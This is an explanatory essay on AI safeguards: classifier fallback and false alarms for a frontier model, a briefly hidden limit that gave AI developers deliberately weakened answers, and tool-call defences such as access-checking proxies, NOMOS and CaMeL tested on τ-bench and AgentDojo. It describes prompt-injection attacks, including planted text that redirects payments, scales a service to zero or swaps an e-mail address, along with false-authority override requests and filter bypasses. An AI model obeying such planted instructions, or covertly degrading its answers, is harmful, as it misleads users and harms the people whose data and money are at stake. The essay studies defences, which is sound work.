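Suppose a nurse asks Fable 5 about a lab result and the biology classifier flags the question. Opus answers under its own name, and the conversation stays with Opus unless the nurse switches back. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, switching back can cause another fallback, because the flagged question is still part of the conversation. One false alarm can therefore affect many later answers. The classifiers also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so text the user didn't write can trigger a fallback too.

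Developers who build their own products on Fable 5 have to request fallback themselves. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that every call must include the setting, and that developers can easily leave it out of features such as retry buttons. Without it, a flagged request returns a refusal. If fallback is on and a classifier intervenes partway through an answer, Opus continues from the words Fable has already written.

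Results from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of agent tasks, suggest how much better fallback is than refusal. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself, that 17.6% of the tasks diverted to Opus passed, and that the overall rate was 22.0%. If the overall rate is a simple average over tasks, about 15% of them fell back:

22.8 × 0.85 + 17.6 × 0.15 ≈ 22.0.

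If those tasks had ended in refusals, the overall rate would have been about 19%.

Fallback suits these subjects because the danger comes from what the stronger model can do. It wouldn't help a bank that forbids investment advice, since advice from a weaker model breaks the same rule. Fallback also depends on the weaker model being safe enough to answer. Opus has its own filters, which can block the request again.

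### Why a rate per session is hard to interpret

Many of the complaints were about harmless questions. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside study, tested Fable 5 on 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard academic benchmark. The classifiers blocked 43 (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. All 43 were among the 60 questions on biology, chemistry, medicine and virology. The classifiers blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, but none of the 15 on computer security.

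Fifteen questions per subject give only rough rates. Still, if the true block rate for high-school biology were 80%, all 15 questions would be blocked less than 4% of the time. The blocks were false alarms in the sense that matters to a student, because the questions were harmless, but they were consistent with Anthropic's policy of sending most biology questions to Opus.

The 36% does not show that Anthropic's 5% was wrong. The test counted blocked requests, and five of its eight subjects were close to the areas the filters covered. Anthropic counted sessions with at least one fallback, across every subject. If each request has the same independent chance q of a flag, the chance of at least one flag in a session of n requests is

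1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

For a filter that flags 0.5% of requests, the result depends heavily on the length of the session:

| Requests in the session | Sessions with at least one flag |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 500 | 92% |

A filter that flags 0.05% of requests, the refusal rate in Anthropic's trial of its finished weapons classifiers, would affect 4.9% of sessions if each session had 100 requests. Comparing that 0.05% with Fable's 5% could make the new filters seem 100 times as strict, but much or all of the difference could come from counting sessions instead of requests.

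Long sessions are common when a model works as an agent. *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by cozypet, points out that a single run can include hundreds of tool calls over several hours, each with its own chance of a flag. Flags also cluster by subject, so a biology student might have a fallback in almost every session and an accountant none, even with an average of under 5%.

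### The hidden limit on AI development

A fourth filter drew the angriest reaction. It covered work on the most advanced language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 says the company worried about speeding up other developers who might not have comparable safeguards. In the original design, Fable 5 answered flagged requests with deliberately weaker help and did not tell the user.

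The original text, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists three ways to weaken the answers: changing the prompt, shifting the model's activations, or making small adjustments to its parameters. Anthropic estimated the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations sent 0.1% of all traffic, the limit would have affected about 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send more traffic than the average customer, so the true share may have been lower, but the 0.03% figure makes the effect on them look negligible.

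In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, calling the covert loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologized the day after launch, and by June 11 it had revised the system card to say that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus, as in the other areas.

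In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic explained that it hid the filter because people can probe a visible one, so a visible filter has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden filter can be narrower, with very few false positives. An attacker who sees each flag can keep rewording a request until one version passes, and hiding the flags makes this harder.

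But hiding the flags also prevents users from reporting mistakes. A researcher who gets a weak answer may blame the model or, worse, rely on the answer in an experiment. Without complaints, outsiders can't check that false positives are rare. A company can tell users when a filter has changed their answer and still keep its exact rules and threshold private, which gives attackers only some of the information.

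Anthropic has also made probing more expensive. At launch, it did not charge for requests that a classifier blocked before any answer appeared. It now charges for these requests in biology, distillation and AI development, and says this is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. Users in these areas are also charged when the block is a false alarm.

Making the filter visible left open whether it should exist. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts the visible cybersecurity and biology filters as frustrating but consistent, and treats the hidden limit as the damaging part. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the AI-development category. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while limiting everyone else. Anthropic has kept the filter for a narrow set of tasks, including in Fable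 5.2.

### The suspension and the safety margin

On June 12 the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic had to exclude foreign nationals but could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a retrained classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

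Anthropic used the return to explain why its filters block so many harmless requests. It deliberately sets them to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably benign, and it calls this a safety margin. For Fable 5, it made the margin much larger than at any earlier launch.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity work into four groups. The filters should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk dual uses, such as penetration testing, which both attackers and hired testers carry out. Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems, are mostly acceptable, but the filters block a large fraction of them as part of the margin. The filters are not meant to block benign uses, such as debugging and responding to an attack.

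By this standard, some early complaints were about clear errors. CSO reported that routine work by Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, was diverted to Opus. The work included incident response, which Anthropic lists as benign.

In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 security requests are harmful. At its ordinary threshold, a classifier flags 90 of the harmful requests and 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so its recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 1%. The company then lowers the threshold to create a margin, and the classifier flags 98 harmful requests and 990 harmless ones. Recall rises to 98% and the false positive rate rises to 10%, which means the classifier catches eight more harmful requests but raises 891 more false alarms.

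That might be a worthwhile tradeoff if a missed request could lead to a serious attack and a false alarm only means that Opus answers instead. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A trick that gets slightly past the filter may unlock only the low-risk requests in the margin, leaving the most dangerous ones blocked. Anthropic classified the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor ones of this kind.

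### The biology update and the case for releasing early

On August 7 Anthropic announced that biology fallbacks had fallen by about 85% in its tests. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 now answers most everyday health and school biology questions itself. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

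Anthropic argued that waiting for a precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including programmers and lawyers, because of a problem in biology. Releasing it early with a broad filter left most biologists little worse off than a delay would have, because they could still use Opus as before.

The case for delaying the release is stronger on safety. A delay would have allowed more testing before the public could attack the filters, and the reported bypass came within three days of launch. The broad filter could protect against gaps in testing only if it caught nearly all dangerous requests. The choice between the two release dates therefore depends more on the filter's recall, the share of dangerous requests it catches, than on how much false alarms annoy users.

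The release also reduced users' privacy. Anthropic required all Fable 5 traffic, including that of business customers, to be kept for 30 days, partly to find attacks and partly to reduce false positives.

### Did the filters start to miss more?

The 85% figure doesn't show what happened to recall. In the example above, the classifier with a wide margin flagged 1,088 requests, and an 85% cut would leave 163. A retrained classifier might reach that number by flagging 98 harmful requests and 65 harmless ones, missing 2 harmful requests. The old classifier with a higher threshold might reach it by flagging 88 harmful requests and 75 harmless ones, missing 12. Ordinary users would be about equally pleased with either classifier.

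Anthropic retrained its biology classifier, so the better outcome is plausible. But Anthropic's only published assurance in August was that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. It gave no recall figure for either version. Anthropic could settle the question by running both versions on the same held-out set of harmful requests, including disguised ones, and publishing the share each caught.

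There is more evidence on cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which came out on September 1, reports a test in which the classifiers caught essentially all the harmful examples, so the test can't show whether they would miss harder ones. In another test, an automated attacker had up to 400 calls per task to get past the filters, and Fable 5.1 was about as resistant as Fable 5. Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, spent about 74 hours attacking the filters and found no universal jailbreak.

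Filters that raise fewer false alarms can also miss more forbidden requests. Claude Sonnet 5's filters block less defensive coding than Fable 5.1's, but they did not catch all the forbidden requests to find flaws in compiled programs. Anthropic considers finding flaws in compiled programs more useful to attackers than searching source code.

Part of the improvement in Fable 5.1 came from Anthropic's decision to allow searches for flaws in source code, which made some requests acceptable that had been correctly blocked under the old rules. Anthropic also widened the safety margin again because the model was better at cyberattacks, but it still expected fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch.

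Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 would bring 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. The biology figure is probably the August cut reported again, since the system card describes the biological safeguards as the same as Fable 5's. Axios also quoted the founder of a company that routes requests between models, who said the interventions were one reason his customers wanted to rely less on Claude. Such complaints push a company to narrow its filters, while a harmful request that the filters miss, like the wrongly granted access that Saltzer and Schroeder described, rarely produces a complaint.

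Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. Multiplying this percentage with the earlier ones would not give a total reduction, because they cover different subjects and use different units.

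Some false alarms will remain however good the classifier becomes, because a hired security tester and a criminal can type the same request. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes expanded programs that let organizations in security and biomedical research apply for Mythos, the version with fewer restrictions. For those users, safety depends more on how carefully Anthropic checks who they are than on the filter.

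## Checking every tool call against access rules

Access rules allow or refuse a tool call based on facts that ordinary software can look up, such as the agent's role, the tool it is calling and the values in the call. Anthropic similarly decides who may use Mythos by checking who the applicant is.

### Hiding forbidden tools

MCP, the common standard for connecting models to tools, has no built-in way to limit an agent to the tools its role requires. A simple workaround is to put the limits in the prompt, for example by telling a model that it is an analytics agent and may call only analytics tools. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared this with a proxy, a program that sits between an agent and its tool servers.

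Each tool has one or more labels, such as "payments" or "analytics", and a policy file lists the labels that each role may use. The proxy then works in two steps:

1. When the agent asks which tools exist, the proxy reads the agent's role from a signed token and returns only the tools with a label that the role allows.
2. When the agent calls a tool, the proxy checks the role and the labels again before passing the call on.

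The second check matters because a model can request a tool that wasn't on its list, either by inventing a name or by following malicious text that mentions one.

Uppala wrote 200 requests designed to draw an agent outside its role. In one, someone claiming to be the chief financial officer told an analytics agent to override the access controls and pay an urgent $5,000 refund. Three models had to choose from 71 to 182 tools, only some of which their role allowed. The table shows how often they chose a forbidden one.

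| Model | No instructions about access | Permitted tools listed in the prompt | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

In the first column, nobody had told the models which tools were off limits, so choosing one wasn't disobedience. In the second, the prompt named every permitted tool and forbade the rest, yet Qwen still chose a forbidden tool for more than a third of the requests. Haiku was most vulnerable to false claims of authority, which succeeded 22% of the time despite the list.

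These rates probably overstate the danger for Haiku, since the test forced every model to call a tool. Uppala also tried 100 requests that no permitted tool could satisfy and let the models decline. With the list in its prompt, Haiku called a tool for only 1 of them, while Llama did so for 87. Even with the proxy, Llama called a tool for 71, so hiding forbidden tools does not stop a model from calling a permitted one that cannot satisfy the request.

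On 140 legitimate requests, the proxy never refused a permitted call, and its median processing time was about 1.5 milliseconds. But the shorter tool list affected how well the models chose tools. Compared with using the prompt alone, Llama's success rate rose from 77.9% to 82.1%, while Qwen's fell from 60.7% to 48.6%.

### What the zero depends on

The proxy's perfect score follows from its design. The proxy runs a call only if the role may use that tool, and a call is unauthorized when the role may not. No unauthorized call can therefore run, whatever the prompt contains and however large or capable the model is. The 200 requests tested whether the proxy's code worked.

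Uppala lists the assumptions behind this argument. The tokens must be genuine, since anyone who steals the signing key can give an agent any role. The tool registry must also be trustworthy. If someone labels a payment tool "analytics", whether maliciously or by mistake, the proxy will offer it to analytics agents, because one matching label is enough.

The third assumption is that the agent can't delegate to a more powerful one. An analytics agent that can't pay a refund might ask a payments agent to do it, and the proxy would allow the call because the payments agent has the right role. The zero also covers only calls that pass through the proxy. Toyoda and colleagues found that an agent that can run code may have other routes.

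*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Narasimha, 2026) proposes a partial remedy for delegation: each call carries the identities of both the agent and the user it works for, and the tool allows only actions that both are permitted to take. If an intern asks a powerful agent to delete a database, the call fails because the intern lacks permission. This works across several agents only if each one passes the user's identity along, and there is no common standard for doing so yet.

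### When the harm is in the argument

A list of permitted tools is often too coarse. Narasimha's example comes from Kubernetes, a system that runs applications as several identical copies spread over many servers. An agent that manages a shop's website may need a tool for changing the number of copies. Increasing the checkout service from five copies to eight helps it handle a busy afternoon, while reducing it to zero shuts it down. Both are calls to the same tool:

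- scale(checkout, 8)
- scale(checkout, 0)

Whether a call is harmful depends on the number of copies. A rule that checks only the tool must allow both calls or refuse both, so the shop's agent would either be unable to handle busy periods or be able to close the checkout. A rule that also checks the argument can refuse the call only when the number of copies is zero.

In Narasimha's design, a gateway between the agent and its tools enforces this rule, and Kubernetes enforces it again. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in a log file to free up capacity by scaling the checkout service to zero. The gateway blocks the call if the agent obeys, and Kubernetes blocks it if the agent uses stolen credentials to bypass the gateway. Other changes to the number of copies in production need a person's approval, which covers only that exact call and expires. This is a design study without measurements,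 so it doesn't show how often the checks would fail in practice.

A ban on scaling to zero still permits one copy, which could be nearly as bad for a service that needs twenty. A minimum for each service would be safer, but somebody has to set it and update it. Narasimha's sample code also contains a small mistake. It allows scaling only in production, so it refuses the same call on a development system, where agents may act without approval according to the paper's table.

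Some harmful actions also involve more than one call. An agent may have good reasons to open a customer file and good reasons to e-mail an outside address, but doing one right after the other could leak the file. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents an add-on for existing agents. Its rules can refer to earlier calls in the session as well as to the agent, the tool, its arguments and the destination address. The add-on can also send a call to a language model or a person for review. Luo and colleagues report no test results. Other systems have rules about where an argument came from, such as whether the user named the payee.

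### Rules for an airline

Most of the evidence on how such rules affect an agent's work comes from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer, and the agent talks to it while using tools to read and change a company's database. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the original version had 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, and its 2025 successor, τ²-bench, added a telecom company.

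*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline tasks, explains that an agent passes a task if the database ends up in exactly the right state and the agent has told the customer every required fact. The scoring doesn't separately check whether the agent followed the policy, so an agent can break a rule and still pass.

The airline's tools carry out any correctly formatted call, even one the policy forbids. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, found that 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures left the database wrong without any error message. They wrote four checks by hand, which raised the model's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. Nearly all the gain came from a check on cancellations, which was right all 161 times it blocked a call. A check on baggage was right only 2 of the 42 times it blocked one.

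### Following a refund rule through NOMOS

NOMOS, a system from the company Corners, uses a language model to turn the policy into rules for checking tool calls, but no model takes part in decisions once the rules are running (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026).

The airline's policy allows an unflown booking to be cancelled on any of four grounds: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is business class, or the customer has insurance that covers the reason for cancelling. Cancelling a booking also refunds it in this test, so the clause limits refunds too. NOMOS turns it into a rule like this:

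1. A language model reads the clause and picks a condition from a fixed list. People wrote the list in advance, along with code to test each condition. Here the model picks "cancellation ineligible" and links it to the cancellation tool.
2. Ordinary software verifies that the condition and the tool exist and that the tool accepts the information the condition needs.
3. The model extracts rules from the policy five times, and NOMOS keeps only those that appear in a majority of the attempts.

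The policy lists when cancellation is allowed, while the rule must identify when to block it. If A, B, C and D are the four grounds, the rule is

block the cancellation if not (A or B or C or D).

One airline task shows what the rule has to stop. As SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark* describes it, a customer claims to have booked that morning, but the booking record is 13 days old. With the rule in place, the exchange would go like this:

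1. The agent looks up the booking, and NOMOS stores the date from the record.
2. The agent believes the customer and calls the cancellation tool.
3. NOMOS finds that the booking is more than 24 hours old and that no other ground applies, so it blocks the call.
4. It returns the rule's number and the policy clause, and the agent can explain the refusal to the customer.

The customer's story makes no difference because the date comes from the airline's record. Reddy and colleagues found the same with their handwritten cancellation check. The agents they tested passed this task in all 16 attempts with the check and in at most 1 of 16 without it.

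The rule depends on the lookup in step 1. When NOMOS has no facts for a prohibition, it lets the call through, and none of its ten airline rules requires the agent to look up a booking before cancelling it. The insurance ground is also hard to verify, since the reason for cancelling usually comes from the customer.

### Testing the rules before use

Many of the rules that the language model extracted could not have worked. For example, the retail policy requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that confirm identity, until the agent had confirmed it, so no conversation could have got past that step. NOMOS detects this kind of loop and removes the two tools from the rule.

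Yu and colleagues found similar defects in 37% of the 79 airline rules that the model proposed and 13% of the 53 retail rules. After repairs, rejections and the removal of duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate experiment without any of these checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

A rule can also run correctly as software but misstate the policy. One telecom policy requires checking that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request, but the model produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. To catch such mistakes, NOMOS tests its rules on past conversations that ended well. It flagged this rule because it would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests.

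### Fewer violations, and fewer actions

Yu and colleagues tested the finished rules on τ²-bench with Google's Gemma 4 26B as the agent. They counted violations with a separate set of handwritten rules, because counting them with NOMOS's own rules would have been circular.

| | Airline, no rules | Airline, NOMOS | Retail, no rules | Retail, NOMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database changes attempted or made | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
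| Share that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Average task success | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Success without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |
| Tasks passed in every run | 20.0% | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.8% |

The figures for NOMOS leave out the calls it blocked. The last row covers five runs per airline task and four per retail task. More generally, if an agent passes a task in c of n runs, the chance that k runs picked at random all succeeded is

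C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For example, a task passed in four of five runs scores 0.8 for one run, 0.6 for two and 0 for all five. On the airline tasks, the gains were statistically significant for two, three and four runs, but not for one or five. None of the changes in retail task success was significant.

Violations fell sharply, and not only because the agent made fewer changes. In retail, it made almost as many changes as before but broke the policy far less often. The airline result calls for more caution because NOMOS cut the number of changes there by two thirds.

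*PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) classifies 24 of the 50 airline tasks as ones in which the agent should refuse the request, so an agent that never changed the database could pass up to 48% of the tasks. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, NOMOS raised average success from 22.8% to 46.8%, but the agent made only 28 changes to the database in 250 conversations, so most of its successes must have been refusals. In retail, where only 7 of 114 tasks call for a refusal, NOMOS didn't raise task success.

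The airline gain still has some value, because an agent that wrongly refunds tickets costs the airline money. But the gain shows little about whether customers with valid requests got better service.

### Wrongly blocked calls

Yu and colleagues looked for mistakes by applying the rules to past conversations in which the unprotected agent had passed the task. The rules would have blocked 109 calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed these calls, and the researchers checked its disputed verdicts against the records.

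Four of the blocks were clear mistakes, all from one airline rule. The policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but lets customers upgrade their cabin if they keep the same flights. NOMOS blocked these upgrades too. The replay before deployment missed this error because it flags only rules that block at least 90% of the calls to a tool.

The handwritten rules contained the same mistake. They would also have blocked all 228 airline calls that NOMOS would have blocked, including the upgrades that should have been allowed, so agreement between two sets of rules is weak evidence that either is right. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes a task in which the correct solution is to upgrade a basic economy booking and then change its flights. NOMOS's rule would block the upgrade, so the customer could not change the flights.

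Whether another 48 of the 109 blocks were correct depends on how one reads the policy, which requires the customer to say yes before the agent changes a booking. If the agent lists two changes and the customer says yes once, Claude considered both approved, but NOMOS requires a separate yes for each. Wrongly blocked calls make up 4% of the sample on NOMOS's strict reading and 48% on Claude's lenient one. The true share is probably lower on either reading, because a sample from successful conversations contains more legitimate calls than usual.

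The strict reading can be frustrating because it can block a booking the customer has already approved. In one conversation, the first attempt failed because of a formatting error, and NOMOS blocked the second because the failed attempt had used up the customer's approval. The agent apologized and transferred the customer to a person, when it could have asked for approval again. Letting an approval last until a booking succeeds would avoid this, but the agent could then change the booking details between attempts.

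### Can fixed rules judge intent?

Kang and colleagues argue that checks on tool calls miss much of what a policy requires. By their count, 29 of 43 airline requirements depend on the conversation or on earlier lookups. For example, an agent could make the same booking call before or after the customer agrees. A check that considers only the call must treat both cases the same way, so it will get one of them wrong.

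Their alternative, PolicyGuard, has a language model check the policy and the whole conversation before every call that changes the database. If it blocks the call, it returns a message listing what is missing, such as an offer of insurance. They compared it with ToolGuard, which turns a policy into fixed code that has no access to the conversation. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, the share of airline tasks passed in all four runs was 72% with neither guard, 58% with ToolGuard and 78% with PolicyGuard. The drop with ToolGuard came from tasks that required a change, where success fell from 50% to 19%.

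This evidence is stronger against ToolGuard than against NOMOS, because NOMOS stores facts from earlier lookups and from what the customer has said. The requirement that the customer say yes accounted for 61% of NOMOS's airline blocks, and a check of the tool call alone could not have enforced it.

PolicyGuard's method also slows conversations. Yu and colleagues built their own version and found that conversations averaged 37.1 seconds with it and 21.3 seconds with NOMOS. Their version made 347 extra model calls in 250 conversations, while NOMOS made none and took about 3 microseconds per decision. The two did not differ significantly in task success. When a locally run model did the checking, the share of tasks passed in all five runs fell to 16%, compared with 32% for NOMOS. These figures come from a competitor's version of PolicyGuard, but calling a model before each change will always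 add time.

NOMOS's method for checking whether an action matches the user's request is still crude. In a separate security test, one of its rules required the user to have asked for a change, but accepted almost any request with a verb such as "update" or "pay". A user asked the agent to send an e-mail, and an attacker's hidden instruction then got the agent to create a calendar event. The rule allowed the event because the user had asked for an action, even though it was a different one. A model given the whole conversation might have detected the mismatch.

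Yu and colleagues reply that their main result holds under either reading of the ambiguous confirmation clause. If one yes can cover several changes, the unprotected agent's violation rate on the airline tasks falls from 66.3% to 36.8%, but the rate with NOMOS stays at 2.6%. They also point out that a model is not a reliable judge of the policy. Claude disagreed with their handwritten rules on 77 of about 160 calls, and in 30 of those cases it was wrong about facts in the record. For example, it decided that bookings made 23 hours earlier had missed the 24-hour cancellation limit.

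This is a good answer to the objection that ambiguity invalidates their measurements, but it doesn't help a company decide what an unclear policy should mean. Reddy and colleagues concede that policies requiring legal interpretation or human judgment need more than fixed checks. Even the test's creators had trouble writing a consistent policy and tasks that matched it. *Benchmark*, a page on a Princeton website, reports known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including contradictions in the policy.

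NOMOS also cannot enforce a clause that its compiler misses. The compiler found possible rules in only six of the airline policy's eight sections, and more than half of the retail violations that NOMOS did not block involved two clauses the compiler had not turned into rules. A company would therefore need someone to compare the finished rules with the policy, which is manageable when there are only ten rules.

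## Tracking where data came from with CaMeL

A rule about arguments, such as a minimum number of copies, works when a company knows in advance which values are acceptable, but for many tools it can't know. An assistant that pays bills has to send money to accounts that nobody listed in advance, so the access rules must allow payments to almost any account. Suppose a user asks the assistant to pay $100 to the account on a bill, but it also reads an e-mail telling it to use a different account. If the assistant obeys the e-mail, it calls the right tool with the right amount, and only the recipient is wrong. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) calls this within-tool hijacking.

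Whether the account number is acceptable depends on where it came from. CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") is a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025. It labels every value with its source and checks the labels before each tool call.

### One model plans and another reads

CaMeL builds on *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023), which proposes dividing an assistant between two models. The planning model receives the user's request and decides which tools to call, but it never receives text from e-mails, files or web pages. The reading model processes that text but can't call tools. The planning model refers to the reading model's results by name, as in "show summary 1 to the user", without receiving their contents.

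This division keeps hidden instructions away from the model that plans the actions. But the DeepMind researchers found a gap in it, as Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. If the plan is to look up Bob's e-mail address in some notes and send him a file, text in the notes can make the reading model return an attacker's address. The plan then runs as written, but the file goes to the attacker.

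CaMeL closes the gap with an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the plan. It works like this:

1. The planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. The interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the reading model, which has to answer in a set format, such as an e-mail address.
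4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people allowed to read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the rule for that tool. According to Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, each rule is a Python function that receives the call, its arguments and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

Values inherit labels from whatever went into them. In the usual method, which Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe, a value is untrusted if any of its inputs was untrusted. If z comes from x and y, the people allowed to read z are those allowed to read both:

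allowed(z) = allowed(x) ∩ allowed(y).

For example, if Ana, Bob and Carl may read one file and Bob, Carl and Dee may read another, only Bob and Carl may read a summary of both.

### Sending Bob his document

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and adds that his address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The planning model might write this program:

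```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
address  = ask_reading_model("Find Bob's e-mail address", notes)
name     = ask_reading_model("Find the document Bob wants", notes)
document = fetch_file(name)
send_email(to=address, body="Here is the document.", attachment=document)
```

Other people can edit the notes, so the company treats them as untrusted. Ana and Bob are the only people allowed to read the notes and the document. The interpreter then assigns these labels:

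| Value | Source | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| notes | Meeting notes | No | Ana and Bob |
| address | Reading model, from the notes | No | Ana and Bob |
| name | Reading model, from the notes | No | Ana and Bob |
| document | Company drive, under a name from the notes | No | Ana and Bob |
| "Here is the document." | The program | Yes | Anyone |

The interpreter lets the program fetch the file even though its name is untrusted, because fetching it sends nothing outside the company. The rule for sending e-mail has to be stricter. Suppose it allows a call if the address is trusted, or if the recipient may already read everything in the message. What happens next depends on the notes:

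- If the notes contain Bob's real address, the e-mail goes out without a question. The address is untrusted, but Bob may read the document.
- If someone has replaced Bob's address with Eve's, the interpreter stops the call, because Eve may not read the document. It can then ask Ana whether to send the document to Eve's address.

If the address is genuine but Bob doesn't have access to the document yet, the interpreter stops this call too and asks Ana the same kind of question. It can't distinguish an attack from an ordinary request to share a file with someone new. Ana can tell them apart if she reads the address carefully, but she is expecting an e-mail to Bob and may approve it without looking. The rule could also accept addresses from her contact list, which would avoid the question about Bob.

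An attacker who can edit the notes could still change the document's name and make the assistant send Bob the wrong file, as long as Bob is allowed to read that file.

### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee in two parts. The agent can make only the tool calls in a program based on the user's request and other trusted information, and each call must satisfy the deployer's rules. A file's contents may decide which branch of the program runs, such as whether to accept or decline an invitation. They can't add a new branch, however persuasive an attacker's text is, because the planning model never receives that text.

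The guarantee holds only if the labels and rules are correct and the user's request is trustworthy. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) point out that an attacker can trick someone into including a malicious prompt in their request, where it reaches the planning model as a trusted instruction. They recommend screening requests first.

CaMeL also doesn't check what the assistant tells the user. If Ana asks for a summary of a contract, hidden text in the contract can make the reading model state the wrong price or advise her to forward the file to a stranger. No tool call breaks a rule, so the summary reaches her. Tallam and Miller suggest checking the final text for suspicious links and instructions. This might catch the advice to forward the file, but not a wrong price, which would look normal.

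Information can also leak through the pattern of permitted calls. For example, if a program fetches a web page once for each unpaid invoice, the page's owner can count the visits to learn how many invoices are unpaid. Tallam and Miller propose limiting loops that depend on confidential data or combining the calls in such loops into one.

Someone also has to write and maintain a rule for each tool. Tallam and Miller expect duplicated and inconsistent rules in a company with hundreds of tools. Rules that are too loose let attacks through, and rules that are too strict lead to so many approval requests that people start approving everything. Willison notes that even Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing attack while jet-lagged.

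### The AgentDojo test

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that handle untrusted data. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has four simulated environments, with 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. In the banking environment, for instance, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the data contains planted instructions to send the attacker as much money as possible. Edoardo Debenedetti, the first author, later led the work on CaMeL.

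They paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment:

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Attack cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (e-mail, calendar and files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

A later version has 14 attacker goals in the workspace environment, which brings the total to 949 cases. After each run, ordinary code checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was met, because the planted text could also mislead a model used as a judge.

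The next table compares agents with and without CaMeL. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results for GPT-4o, so they reprinted the published results next to their own results for the undefended model. The other rows come from Li and colleagues, who adapted CaMeL's released code.

| Model | Tasks solved without CaMeL | Tasks solved with CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
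|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 53.6% | 57.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.5% | 48.4% | 22.3% | 0% |
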